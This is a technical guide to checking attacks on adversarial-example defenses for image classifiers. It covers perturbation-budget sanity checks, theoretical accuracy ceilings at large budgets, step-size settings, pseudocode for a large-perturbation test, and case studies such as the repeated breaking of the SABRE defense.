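Athalye and colleagues list two warning signs about an attack's budget. The first is an unbounded attack that does not reach 100% success, like the original attack on Defense-GAN. The second is a success rate that does not rise with the perturbation budget. The argument for both depends on which images the attacker may choose from, so an evaluator can apply them without knowing how the defense works.

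### A larger budget keeps every earlier option

For an input x, let B(x, ε) be the set of images the attacker may submit, meaning those with all values between 0 and 1 that lie within ε of x. If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, every image within ε₁ of x is also within ε₂ of it:

B(x, ε₁) ⊆ B(x, ε₂)

Every perturbation allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one, so an adversarial example found at the smaller budget is still available at the larger one. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses the same nesting of allowed perturbations to define when one adversary is stronger than another.

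Let S(ε) be the share of test inputs x with at least one misclassified image in B(x, ε). This is the success rate of a perfect attack. It equals the ordinary error rate at ε = 0 and never falls as ε grows. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) call the graph of S a robustness curve in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*.

A real attack gives only a lower bound on this curve, and that bound can fall as the budget grows. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images succeeds on 300 at ε = 8/255 but on only 250 at ε = 16/255. The 300 adversarial examples from the first run are also valid at the larger budget, so the second run missed at least 50 vulnerable images. The drop may have a harmless cause. For example, FGSM can step over a misclassified region that a shorter step would have hit.

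A success rate that stays flat as the budget grows is weaker evidence of a faulty attack than one that falls. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to check that a larger budget "strictly increases" the success rate, but since a larger budget allows every perturbation a smaller one does, the only guarantee is that the best possible rate doesn't drop. Risse and colleagues construct a toy dataset on which a classifier's robust error is 50% both at some ε and at twice that ε. Such plateaus are less likely on real images, whose distances to the decision boundary vary a lot. When Risse and colleagues ran PGD on small CIFAR-10 networks, the error of an ordinary network rose from 60% at ε = 1/255 to 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. The error of an adversarially trained network rose from 38% to 68% and 92% at the same budgets.

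### At ε = 1 the attacker can submit any image

Any two pixel values between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other.

Suppose the classifier assigns label a to some image u and a different label b to some image v. For any test input with true label y, at least one of a and b differs from y. The attacker submits the image with that wrong label, and the classifier misclassifies it. This works on every input, so the true robust accuracy at ε = 1 is 0%.

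With a large enough budget, an attacker can replace the input with an ordinary image of another class, which doesn't require a gradient. On CIFAR-10, one frog photograph that the defense labels correctly can replace every input that is not a frog, and one correctly labeled truck photograph can replace every frog. The defense then misclassifies every input. Carlini and colleagues likewise write that an unbounded attack should reach 100% success, if only by switching the input to an instance of another class. If PGD leaves 40% accuracy at ε = 1, it has done worse than substituting these two photographs, which would leave 0%.

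A smaller budget is often enough to reach a real image of another class. Risse and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one of a different class. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distances ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, so a budget of 0.70 is enough to turn any of them into a real photograph from another class. For MNIST, they ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, because turning one digit into another almost always means changing at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white or the reverse.

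### At ε = 0.5 every image can become the same gray

Every value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can therefore turn any image into a solid gray one in which every value is 0.5.

A deterministic classifier gives this gray image a single label, say "ship". If the attacker submits it in place of every test image, the classifier is right only on the ships. Its accuracy under the best attack therefore cannot exceed the fraction of test images that are ships, which is 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

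Two papers with overlapping authors describe the limit differently, and both are right because they consider different budgets. Athalye and colleagues wrote in 2018 that any classifier should have 0% robustness under unbounded distortion. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that accuracy at an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.5 cannot be better than random guessing. Forcing accuracy to 0% requires a budget that reaches images with different labels, while the gray image alone only limits accuracy to 10%. "Random guessing" is also imprecise, because if 90% of the test images belonged to one class, a classifier could keep 90% accuracy at ε = 0.5 by giving every image that label.

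Bhagoji and colleagues prove a more general version. If an attacker can turn two images from different classes into the same third image, no classifier can be right on both under attack. At ε = 0.5 this applies to every such pair, which limits accuracy on two balanced classes to 50%. It applies to some pairs at a much smaller ε, because an attacker needs a budget of only half the distance between two images to move either one to their midpoint. Risse and colleagues say a CIFAR-10 classifier must start trading accuracy for robustness at about ε = 0.25, close to the smallest distance between classes, but by the midpoint argument the trade-off begins at about half that distance.

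The ceiling on accuracy can also take effect abruptly. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined an MNIST model with a proven accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5, the gray image limits the same model to roughly 10%. High accuracy at a budget that looks large is therefore not a warning sign in itself, so the test needs a budget at which the attack is certain to succeed.

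### The same argument under ℓ2

An ℓ2 perturbation of at most ½√n can turn any image with n values solid gray, and one of at most √n can turn it into any other image. The table gives the resulting upper limits on accuracy for ten balanced classes. Its ℓ2 distances are not normalized by the number of pixels.

| What the attacker can reach from any image | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget, MNIST | ℓ2 budget, CIFAR-10 | Highest possible accuracy |
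|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid gray | 0.5 | 14 | 27.7 | 10% |
| Every valid image | 1 | 28 | 55.4 | 0% |

Real images give tighter limits. Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9. With a budget of 9, an attacker can therefore replace at least half the digits with real digits of another class. A defense that labels those replacements correctly is wrong by the original labels, so its accuracy at this budget is at most 50%, and its median adversarial example cannot be further away than 9. The largest distance Risse and colleagues measured from an image to the nearest one with a different label was 10.18 for MNIST and 18.57 for CIFAR-10. Unlike the ceilings in the table, these limits assume that the defense labels the replacement images correctly.

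### What a shortfall proves

Suppose an attack with ε = 1 succeeds on 70% of the test images. An adversarial example exists for every image at this ε, so the attack failed to find one for the other 30%. The same reasoning applies to SABRE, a 2024 defense. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) points out that SABRE's evaluation showed about 92.66% accuracy at ε = 0.5.

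Obfuscated gradients can cause this shortfall, but so can a badly configured attack. For example, seven PGD steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 14/255, or about 0.055, from where it starts. If the attack starts at the original image, raising ε to 1 does not let it move pixels any farther than that, so its success rate will stay flat even against a network with good gradients.

The shortfall also does not show how robust the defense is at small ε. That badly configured attack would also fail at ε = 1 against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has some robustness at 8/255. The accuracy measured at the small budget is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the evaluator no longer has a good reason to think it is close to the true figure. Full success at ε = 1 proves little either, since even a weak attack may succeed with a budget that large. Athalye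 and colleagues warn that their signs may not cover every case of gradient masking.

### Classifiers and attacks that change the guarantee

A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, keeps 10% accuracy on ten balanced classes at every budget. This is consistent with the gray-image ceiling, and the 0% result doesn't apply because it requires a classifier that outputs at least two labels. This exception rarely matters in practice, because any classifier whose ordinary accuracy exceeds the share of the largest class must output more than one label.

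A model that can abstain or flag an input as suspicious may reject the gray image. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) counts such a model as robust on an input if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every allowed change to it. An attack therefore has to find an image that the model accepts and labels wrongly.

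If a model can reject inputs, the gray image no longer limits its accuracy at ε = 0.5, but an attack at ε = 1 is still guaranteed to succeed. A model that is useful on ordinary images must accept some from at least two classes, so the attacker can replace the original image with an accepted one from a different class.

Tramèr proves that any detector robust at ε can be turned into an equally robust classifier at ε/2. When the detector rejects an attacked image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. Such an image exists because the original image is within ε/2 of the attacked one. Any image the search finds is at most ε from the original, where the detector's accepted labels are correct. The search is far too slow to use in practice, but the construction can still be used to check published claims, including those at small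 budgets. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known.

The guarantee also holds only if the attacker can change the whole image. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move a network's internal representation of an input any distance, but only in a random direction. If the classifier must always give a label, this attacker succeeds with probability at least nearly one half for at least one class. A classifier that may abstain can resist the attack if the classes are far enough apart.

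A similar restriction appears in the evaluation of AI-Guardian, a defense that reportedly kept attack success below 15% even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of an image. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) calls this result "exceptionally unlikely" but not mathematically impossible, because a model could in principle classify images by their borders alone. The paper's attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25.

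*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomized model's loss on an input as the probability of a wrong label, and the adversary maximizes the expected error. The gray-image ceiling still holds on average for these models. A model's probabilities for the ten labels on the gray image sum to 1, so with balanced classes its expected accuracy there is exactly 10%.

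A randomized model's accuracy does not necessarily fall to 0%. A model that ignores its input and guesses evenly among ten labels has 10% expected accuracy at every budget. For a more useful model, how far an attack can lower accuracy depends on how reliable the model is. If it labels some truck image correctly 95% of the time, replacing a frog image with that truck image produces an error at least 95% of the time.

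The measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. Athalye and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong in all ten trials. Under that rule, an attack on the even guesser would succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even though no attack could do better. An evaluator should therefore compare expected accuracy with the ceiling, or calculate the highest success rate possible under the stricter rule.

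For a targeted attack, which seeks a particular wrong label, ε = 1 guarantees success if the model gives that label to at least one valid image. A budget of ε = 0.5 does not, because the gray image has only one label. With ten balanced classes and a random wrong target for each image, that label matches the target about one time in ten. So a targeted attack that falls well short of 100% at ε = 0.5 may be working properly.

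An attack can change an image's true label, for example by replacing a dog with a cat. If the model then predicts "cat", it has classified the new image correctly, and whether the attack succeeded depends on the definition. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions in the literature, which compare the model's new prediction with its original prediction, the original image's true label, or the new image's true label.

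The guarantee at ε = 1 holds if the evaluator keeps the original label, as most image benchmarks do, or compares the classifier's new answer with its old one. If the evaluator uses the new image's true label, a perfect classifier would never fail at any budget. An imperfect one still fails on every input at ε = 1, because the attacker can submit any image the classifier misclassifies. But the gray-image argument no longer works, because solid gray has no true label among the ten classes.

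True labels can change well before ε = 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits by hand within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, and people then gave 88% of them a different label, compared with 26% at a budget of 0.3. The model with proven accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 matched people's labels on only 12% of the digits altered at that budget. The proof was correct, but it used the original labels, which people no longer gave to most of the images. Success at such budgets is therefore little evidence that a model has a weakness worth fixing. Keeping the original label is still the right choice for testing an attack, because it makes success possible on every input.

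## Running the large-perturbation test

The large-perturbation test reruns an existing attack with larger and larger budgets and checks that it eventually succeeds on every image. The evaluator works in this order:

1. Fix the attack that produced the headline robust accuracy.
2. Choose a series of budgets, from the claimed ε up to one that covers the whole input range.
3. Run the attack at each budget on the same test images.
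4. Plot accuracy against ε.

The main difficulty is choosing the attack's settings. An attack that works well at 8/255 may be unable to use a budget of 128/255 unless the evaluator also changes the step size or number of steps.

### The attack and the budgets

The test can support the headline figure only if the same attack produced both results. The evaluator therefore changes only the perturbation budget and the settings that depend on it, and keeps the same loss function, BPDA substitute (if any) and access to the full defense.

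Some headline figures combine the results of several attacks. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for benchmarking, consists of three gradient-based attacks and one gradient-free attack, and an image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The gradient-free attack might break every image at ε = 1 even if the defense's gradients are useless. The combined figure would not show that the other three attacks had failed, so each attack needs its own curve.

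Doubling the budget each time gives a convenient series. For a claim at 8/255 under ℓ∞, the budgets are 8/255, 16/255, 32/255, 64/255, 128/255 and 255/255. At 128/255 the attack can turn any image solid gray, and at 255/255 it can reach every valid image. For an ℓ2 claim at 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the budgets are 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 55.5. The series stops at 55.5 because no two images are more than about 55.4 apart. A run at ε = 0 should reproduce the ordinary accuracy. If it doesn't, the script probably has a bug, such as pixel values on the wrong scale.

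Some models also need testing at perturbation budgets below the usual ones. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, raised ε from 2/255 to 32/255, but white-box success stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% for convolutional networks and between 99.5% and 100% for vision transformers. The paper concludes that success rate and perturbation size capture different aspects of an attack. For the transformers, a simpler explanation is that the attacks already succeeded on nearly every image at 2/255, so the rate had little room to rise.

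The result for the convolutional networks is more suspicious, because about 6% of attacks still failed after a sixteenfold increase in the budget. Attacks on ordinary networks rarely fail at budgets that large. The ordinary network that Risse and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had 100% error at 8/255. The medical figures are averages, so a few resistant models could explain the remaining failures. A weak attack could also explain them, and a budget of 32/255 is too small to tell which.

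A subset of the test images is usually enough. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses 1,000 images, with equal numbers from each class. Using the same images at every budget ensures that accuracy does not change because the sample did.

### Step size and number of steps

Under ℓ∞, one PGD step changes a pixel value by at most the step size α, so K steps change it by at most

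reach = K · α

Ten steps of 2/255 can move an image at most 20/255 from its starting point. That is enough for a budget of 8/255, but a budget of 128/255 needs at least 64 such steps. With ten, a run that starts at the original image ends at the same image for ε = 32/255 as for ε = 1, at least against a deterministic defense. If accuracy is identical to the last digit at several large budgets, the evaluator should first check whether the steps can cover those budgets.

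A reach equal to ε is the bare minimum. A random start may put a pixel value at one end of its allowed range when the adversarial example needs it at the other end, 2ε away. Steps also cancel out when the gradient changes sign along the way. One common choice is therefore to make the reach 2.5 times the budget:

α = 2.5 · ε / K

This gives exactly 2/255 for ten steps at 8/255. For larger budgets, the evaluator can take larger steps or more of them.

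| Budget | Step size with ten steps | Number of steps of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 |
| 32/255 | 8/255 | 40 |
| 128/255 | 32/255 | 160 |
| 255/255 | about 64/255 | 319 |

Taking ten large steps requires little computation, but at ε = 1 each step moves a pixel value by a quarter of the whole range and can jump over a misclassified region. Steps of 2/255 follow the gradient more closely but take about 32 times as much computation at that budget. A reasonable compromise is to use 100 steps at every budget and scale the step size by the formula. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255, and that the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the budget.

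An attack can take too few steps even when those steps are large enough to span the perturbation budget. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks with PGD under a small ℓ2 budget. They used step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10, with five restarts each, and kept the most damaging result for each image. Even ten of the smaller steps could span the budget. One network, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct answers after ten steps but only 8.4% after 200 at the same ε. For DINO ViT-S/16, the same increase in steps lowered the figure by only 2.0 percentage points.

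The share of images that survived ten steps had almost no correlation with which networks would collapse later (rank correlation −0.006). The ten-step attack's gain over a single step, relative to the effect predicted by the gradient at the original image, was a much better predictor (rank correlation 0.811). So if ten-step PGD does far more damage than FGSM, the evaluator has particular reason to try more steps.

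The longer attack raised the computation from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, so evaluators are tempted to stop early. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not increase. Running this check only at the claimed ε and at one or two large budgets takes much less computation than running it at every budget.

### Clipping, starting points and restarts

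The projection after each PGD step has to use the new budget. Under ℓ2, the attack first shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is too long, then clips the pixels to the range 0 to 1. Clipping can only move the image closer to the original, so the result stays within the budget.

With pixels scaled to [0, 1], the pixel range is the only remaining limit at ε = 1 under ℓ∞. If the script doesn't clip pixel values to that range, the attack can succeed with invalid images, and these can bring the accuracy curve to zero. The evaluator should check that the final images are within the limits before counting successes, because images that exceed them are not evidence about the defense's robustness.

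With random restarts, an image counts as broken if any run breaks it. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starting points have worked well in earlier research. At a large budget, however, a random start can make the test too easy. Suppose the attack adds a random number between −1 and 1 to each pixel value and clips the result to between 0 and 1. On average, half the values land on exactly 0 or 1, whatever the original image was. The image is now mostly noise, and a classifier may well get it wrong before the attack takes its first step.

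The rounding classifier from the first section shows how random starts can hide a useless gradient. Its input was 0.47, the right answer was "dark", and the slope of the loss was zero. At ε = 1, a random start lands above 0.50, where the classifier answers "bright", about 48.5% of the time. With ten random starts, at least one lands there 99.9% of the time, so the attack almost always succeeds without using the gradient. A run that starts at 0.47 never moves, so it fails and correctly reveals that the gradient is useless.

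At least one run should therefore start at the original image, or within the small claimed ε of it, and the evaluator should score that run separately. It also helps to record what fraction of images the classifier gets wrong at the random starting points. If that fraction is close to 100%, success from those starts gives no information about the gradient.

### Randomized defenses

Against a randomized defense, the evaluator must also choose m, the number of random draws that EOT averages at each step. The random error in this average is proportional to 1/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. No single m suits every defense, but the evaluator can double m and see whether the attack's success rate rises. If it does, the earlier m was too small.

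Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the randomness to a single draw, which makes the defense deterministic. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't the cause and the attack needs to be corrected. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate start to fall.

Scoring also needs random draws, and these should be new because an attack can overfit to the draws it was optimized on, such as the 21 fixed patterns that Xie and colleagues attacked. The plot should show the average accuracy over the new draws.

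### Getting the curve from fewer runs

Some attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, look for the smallest change that works instead of the most damaging change within a fixed ε. One run gives a distance for each image, and the success rate at any ε is the share of images whose distance is no greater than ε. Sorting the distances therefore gives the whole curve. Suppose an attack of this type under ℓ∞ breaks five images at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20. Its success rate is 60% at 8/255, 80% at 16/255 and 100% at 64/255.

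This curve tests only the attack that produced it. If the headline accuracy came from PGD, a good curve from Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack does not show that PGD was working. The two attacks can still be compared at the claimed ε under the same norm. If Carlini and Wagner's attack breaks images within ε that PGD missed, the headline accuracy was too high.

PGD can produce the same kind of distance through binary search. For each image, the evaluator tries a middle budget, then a smaller one if the attack succeeds or a larger one if it fails. About eight runs per image are enough to find the smallest successful budget among the 255 multiples of 1/255. The method assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. If PGD fails at 32/255 on an image it could break at 16/255, the search moves upward and overstates the distance. The search still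 ends with a real adversarial example, so the distance is still an upper bound on the true minimum.

A quicker check is to run PGD without projecting back to the perturbation budget, clipping only to valid pixel values, until the label changes. Under ℓ∞, this is the same as PGD at ε = 1, because that budget allows every valid image. 128 steps of 2/255 are enough to move a pixel from one end of its range to the other. Nothing in the attack keeps the change small, so the final distance may be well above the minimum, and the check is better for finding out whether the attack can succeed at all than for measuring robustness.

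Success rate is the right measure for an attack with a stated budget, but an unbounded attack should always reach 100%, so its success rate can't be used to distinguish a strong defense from a weak one. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance to the adversarial examples instead. In the five-image example, the median is 0.03, but one image raises the mean to 0.064. The median is also more useful when the attack fails on some images. The evaluator can treat the distance for those images as infinite, and the median is still finite as long as they make up fewer than half of the total. Leaving them out would hide the failures the test is meant to detect.

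### Carrying successes forward

The evaluator can save each adversarial example and count it at every larger budget, since it is still allowed there. In the earlier case of 1,000 images, an attack broke 300 at 8/255 and only 250 at 16/255. If 200 images are in both groups, carrying the first set forward gives 350 broken images at 16/255. This is a better estimate of the model's vulnerability than either run alone.

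But the carried curve hides the drop from 300 to 250, a warning that the attack may be faulty. The number of carried successes can never fall, even if the attack finds nothing new, so the evaluator should publish the raw curve as well.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (Friedewald, Alla and colleagues, October 2026) audited a small simulated quantum classifier that labels power-grid recordings as normal or tampered with. The attacker could adjust two quantities describing the state of the grid, by at most 0.15 in the main results. The researchers trained five versions of the model, one complete and four with parts removed, from each of ten random seeds, which gave 50 cases. They would claim robustness for a case only if PGD with ε = 3 and 40 steps could change the model's answer on one example. PGD succeeded in all 50 cases.

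Grid measurements have no natural range from 0 to 1, so the argument about gray images doesn't apply here. The attack should still succeed at ε = 3, because the simulated tampering affects the same two quantities and changes neither by more than 0.25. The attacker can easily remove the tampering from one recording or add it to another. Doing so changes the recording's true label, and Friedewald and colleagues warn that this makes their main accuracy figures hard to interpret. It is still correct to keep the original label when checking the attack.

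One example per case is weak evidence. Ten of the 50 cases reuse results from another version of the model, which leaves 40 separate checks. If PGD failed on one example in 20, it would still pass 40 independent checks about 13% of the time, and these checks weren't fully independent because the versions shared data. The test could catch an attack that fails completely but might miss one that fails occasionally.

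For the main curve, the researchers carried the strongest attack at each budget forward to the next. The complete model's accuracy fell from 72.5% at ε = 0 to 6.5% at ε = 0.15. They also checked that the loss along this curve never decreased. Carrying attacks forward guarantees this, so the check can detect a programming error but not a weak attack.

In the separate PGD results, the loss fell at some point as the budget grew in five of the 40 distinct cases, so PGD did worse with a larger budget. The carried curve does not show these drops. They are not very surprising for an attack with ten steps and no restarts, and they don't overturn the results.

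### A normal curve and a plateau

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, proposed a defense in which a second network estimates how an attack may have changed a classifier's answer and corrects it. They attacked the two networks together with 40-step PGD on CIFAR-10. The table compares their results with those of a hypothetical defense with masked gradients.

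| Budget | Accuracy of the real defense | Share of its correct answers the attack broke | Accuracy of the invented defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.72% | – | 82% |
| 8/255 | 44.83% | 46% | 45% |
| 16/255 | 26.59% | 68% | 42% |
| 32/255 | 14.66% | 82% | 41% |
| 64/255 | 8.12% | 90% | 40% |
| 128/255 | – | – | 40% |
| 255/255 | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The real curve looks normal. Each doubling of the budget from 8/255 to 64/255 breaks between 41% and 45% of the images that survived the previous one, and accuracy ends at zero. (The paper prints the last budget as 255/25, apparently a slip. With clipping to valid pixels, both budgets allow the same images.)

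The attack's settings make the last two results harder to interpret. Forty steps of 0.007, the setting in the paper's main experiments, can change a pixel by at most 0.28, or about 71/255. To move a pixel by 64/255, PGD would need 36 of its 40 steps to go in the same direction, so some of the remaining 8.12% may be due to too few steps. A change of 0.28 is also too small to turn most images gray. The 0% at the full budget almost certainly required larger steps or random starts, and the paper doesn't specify which. If it was random starts, noise may account for much of that result. The steady fall from 8/255 to 64/255 is therefore better evidence of a useful gradient than the 0%.

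The reported accuracy can also be inexact even when the curve is normal. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the same defense's accuracy to 39.43%, about five points below the PGD result.

The invented defense has almost the same accuracy at 8/255, so a reader could not tell the two apart from that figure alone. Even if the evaluator scales the steps so that the attack can reach the edge of the allowed perturbation, accuracy stops falling at about 40%. At 128/255, the gray image limits robust accuracy to 10%, so the attack misses adversarial examples for at least 30% of the test images. At ε = 1, it misses them for 40%.

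Failures like this also occur without any defense. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six ordinary classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard gradient attacks on the three convolutional networks left accuracy above zero even with no limit on the perturbation. The networks were so confident that numerical errors made the computed gradient exactly zero on many images. For one network, VGG-16, allowing larger perturbations sometimes made the attack less successful.

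Running the same attack on several models can help an evaluator interpret a failed attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. PGD with 400 steps and a large budget broke all of them except one based on a compression model called Hyperprior, and the paper attributes that exception to gradient masking. Since the attack script worked on the other models, a general fault in it is unlikely. The attack's success on those models doesn't completely rule out that it used too few steps on Hyperprior, because one defense may need more than another.

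Addepalli and colleagues' own adversarially trained networks showed the normal pattern. Their accuracy under seven-step PGD fell steadily to zero as the perturbation grew, both on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Addepalli and colleagues also point out that a perturbation of 32/255 often changes what a person sees in a CIFAR-10 image, so accuracy at perturbations that large should not count in a defense's favor.

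### Pseudocode and pass rule

The procedure below is for an ℓ∞ robustness claim at 8/255. K is the number of steps, R the number of random starts, and m the number of gradients to average, which is 1 for a deterministic defense.

```
budgets = [0, 8/255, 16/255, 32/255, 64/255, 128/255, 1]
saved = {}                        # adversarial examples so far

for eps in budgets:
    alpha = 2.5 * eps / K         # reach is 2.5 * eps
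    for each test image x with label y:
        for start in [x] + R random points within eps of x:
            z = clip(start, 0, 1)
            repeat K times:
                g = mean of m gradients of the loss at z
                z = z + alpha * sign(g)
                z = clip(z, x - eps, x + eps)
                z = clip(z, 0, 1)
            if defense(z) != y:
                record a success for this eps, x and start
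                saved[x] = z

    from_original[eps] = accuracy, counting only runs from x
    raw[eps]           = accuracy, counting all runs at this eps
    carried[eps]       = accuracy, counting every image in saved

plot all three against eps
```

For a deterministic classifier that always gives a label, the attack passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- At ε = 0, accuracy equals the model's ordinary accuracy.
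- At 128/255, accuracy is no higher than the share of the largest class.
- At ε = 1, accuracy is 0%, counting only the runs that started at the original images.
- Raw accuracy does not rise from one budget to the next, apart from a few images that more steps or restarts can account for.

Strictly, the attack fails the test if even one image survives at ε = 1. If only a few survive, the evaluator can double K and try again. If the attack then passes, the evaluator must rerun it at the claimed ε with the new K and report the lower accuracy, because the original headline figure came from an attack that failed the test. If accuracy still doesn't reach zero, the headline figure should not count as evidence of robustness until someone finds and fixes the cause.

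Randomized models need a different accuracy limit at ε = 1. If the model labels at least one image from each of two classes correctly 95% of the time, a working attack should reduce expected accuracy to about 5% or less. For a model that can reject inputs, the pseudocode should record a success only if the model also accepts z.

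## Finding the cause when the attack fails at large budgets

A failed large-perturbation test doesn't show what stopped the attack, but three measurements from the failed runs can narrow down the cause: how far each image moved from its starting point, the largest entry of the gradient at the first step, and the change in the loss. An image that never moved probably had a zero gradient. One that stopped well inside its budget may have needed larger steps or more of them. If an image reached the edge of its budget and the loss hardly rose, the gradient was nonzero but pointed in a poor direction for raising the loss.

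Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) automated much of this diagnosis with six indicators in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They examine the gradients on ten images before running the full attack. An evaluator whose test has already failed can start by checking the settings and the code, since this takes little work and errors there can produce the same symptoms as a masked gradient.

### Too little distance or too few steps

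The formula for reach, K · α, applies when each step uses the sign of the gradient or rescales the gradient to a fixed length. If the script multiplies α by the raw gradient instead, small gradients give small steps, and the attack may hardly move at any budget. Pintor and colleagues reproduced an evaluation with this fault for one detector from a published defense. Accuracy was 77% after 50 PGD steps without rescaling and 1% after 100 steps with rescaling.

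An attack with enough reach can also fail because it stops too early. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss found so far and flag a run if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. They flagged every image in the evaluation of a defense that combines several networks. Its designers had tested it with only ten PGD steps. Accuracy was 48% after those ten steps and 0% after 100.

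If accuracy at ε = 1 doesn't move after the evaluator scales α with ε and doubles K, the cause lies elsewhere.

### Bugs in the attack and its wrappers

PGD sometimes finds an adversarial example and then moves away from it in a later step. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image of the run even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Against one defense with a very uneven loss surface, this hid successful attacks on 23% of the images. The pseudocode in the previous section has the same weakness, because it checks the label only after the last step. Moving the check inside the loop fixes this.

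Other bugs are in the wrappers, the code that connects an attack to a defense. For example, some defenses clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the robustness literature, Kassis and colleagues found that the code for these defenses computed incorrect gradients through the cleaning process, and they released a corrected version called DiffBreak.

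To locate a bug, an evaluator can first run the attack script on an undefended network, where a working attack should leave close to 0% accuracy. They can then add the defense's components and wrappers one at a time and inspect the first one that brings the accuracy back up.

### SABRE and its four versions

SABRE, the defense with about 92.66% reported accuracy at ε = 0.5, puts a preprocessor in front of an adversarially trained network. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. No defense can do much better than guessing at ε = 0.5, by the gray-image argument, so their attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

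Carlini points to other warning signs in the same evaluation. On a dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. In another comparison, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy less than the single step of FGSM.

Diallo and Patras replied that the limit at ε = 0.5 is "theoretically sound" but doesn't guarantee that any attack will find the perturbations. They are right, which means the 92.66% accuracy under attack reflects the attack's failure to find them. They also argued that SABRE filters noisy inputs more strongly, so an attacked recording can end up cleaner than an ordinary one. This might explain why a weak attack raises accuracy. An attacker could still submit the unaltered recording, so accuracy under the best attack can't exceed 83.57%.

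A single line of code in SABRE's evaluation caused the attack to fail. SABRE's designers described it as differentiable from end to end, but that line wrapped the preprocessor in BPDA, which replaced its useful gradient with that of the identity function. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%, and raising the number of steps from 7 to 100 reduced it to 0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy also fell to 0%.

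Diallo and Patras acknowledged the result and released a second version, which rounds each pixel before the rest of the defense. They said that rounding had always been part of SABRE, although the paper doesn't describe it. They wrote their own rounding function so that it would have a gradient. If u is the pixel value multiplied by 1 or 10, depending on the number of decimals, the function computes approximately

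round(u) − c · u

and divides the result by the same factor. Here c is a small positive constant. The rounded part is flat between its jumps, so the slope is −c. Backpropagation therefore multiplies the gradient for every pixel by a negative number. PGD uses only the sign, so the small size of c makes no difference, but the minus sign reverses every step. The attack was moving each pixel away from the adversarial examples.

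This time Carlini inserted a BPDA wrapper, which gave the rounding function a slope of +1. The attack then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image against a model that Carlini had trained with the published code. On MNIST, where this version of the defense rounds every pixel to black or white, it succeeded on 21%. Much of the remaining robustness is probably real, because most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1 and a change of 0.3 can't push them past 0.5. But SABRE adds nothing to that robustness, since earlier work had measured only 13% attack success against black-and-white rounding alone. When Carlini rounded MNIST pixels to one decimal instead, the attack succeeded every time.

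The third version, in late May 2024, changed about 300 lines and came with a CIFAR-10 model trained by the designers. One new line rounded the inputs to eight levels without approximating a gradient for that step. The gradient was therefore exactly zero, PGD made no progress, and the defense appeared to have 90% accuracy. Carlini disabled the line while computing the attack and restored it for the final scoring, which gave 0% accuracy. Leaving out a component had failed against PixelDefend, but it worked here because rounding to eight levels changes an image fairly little.

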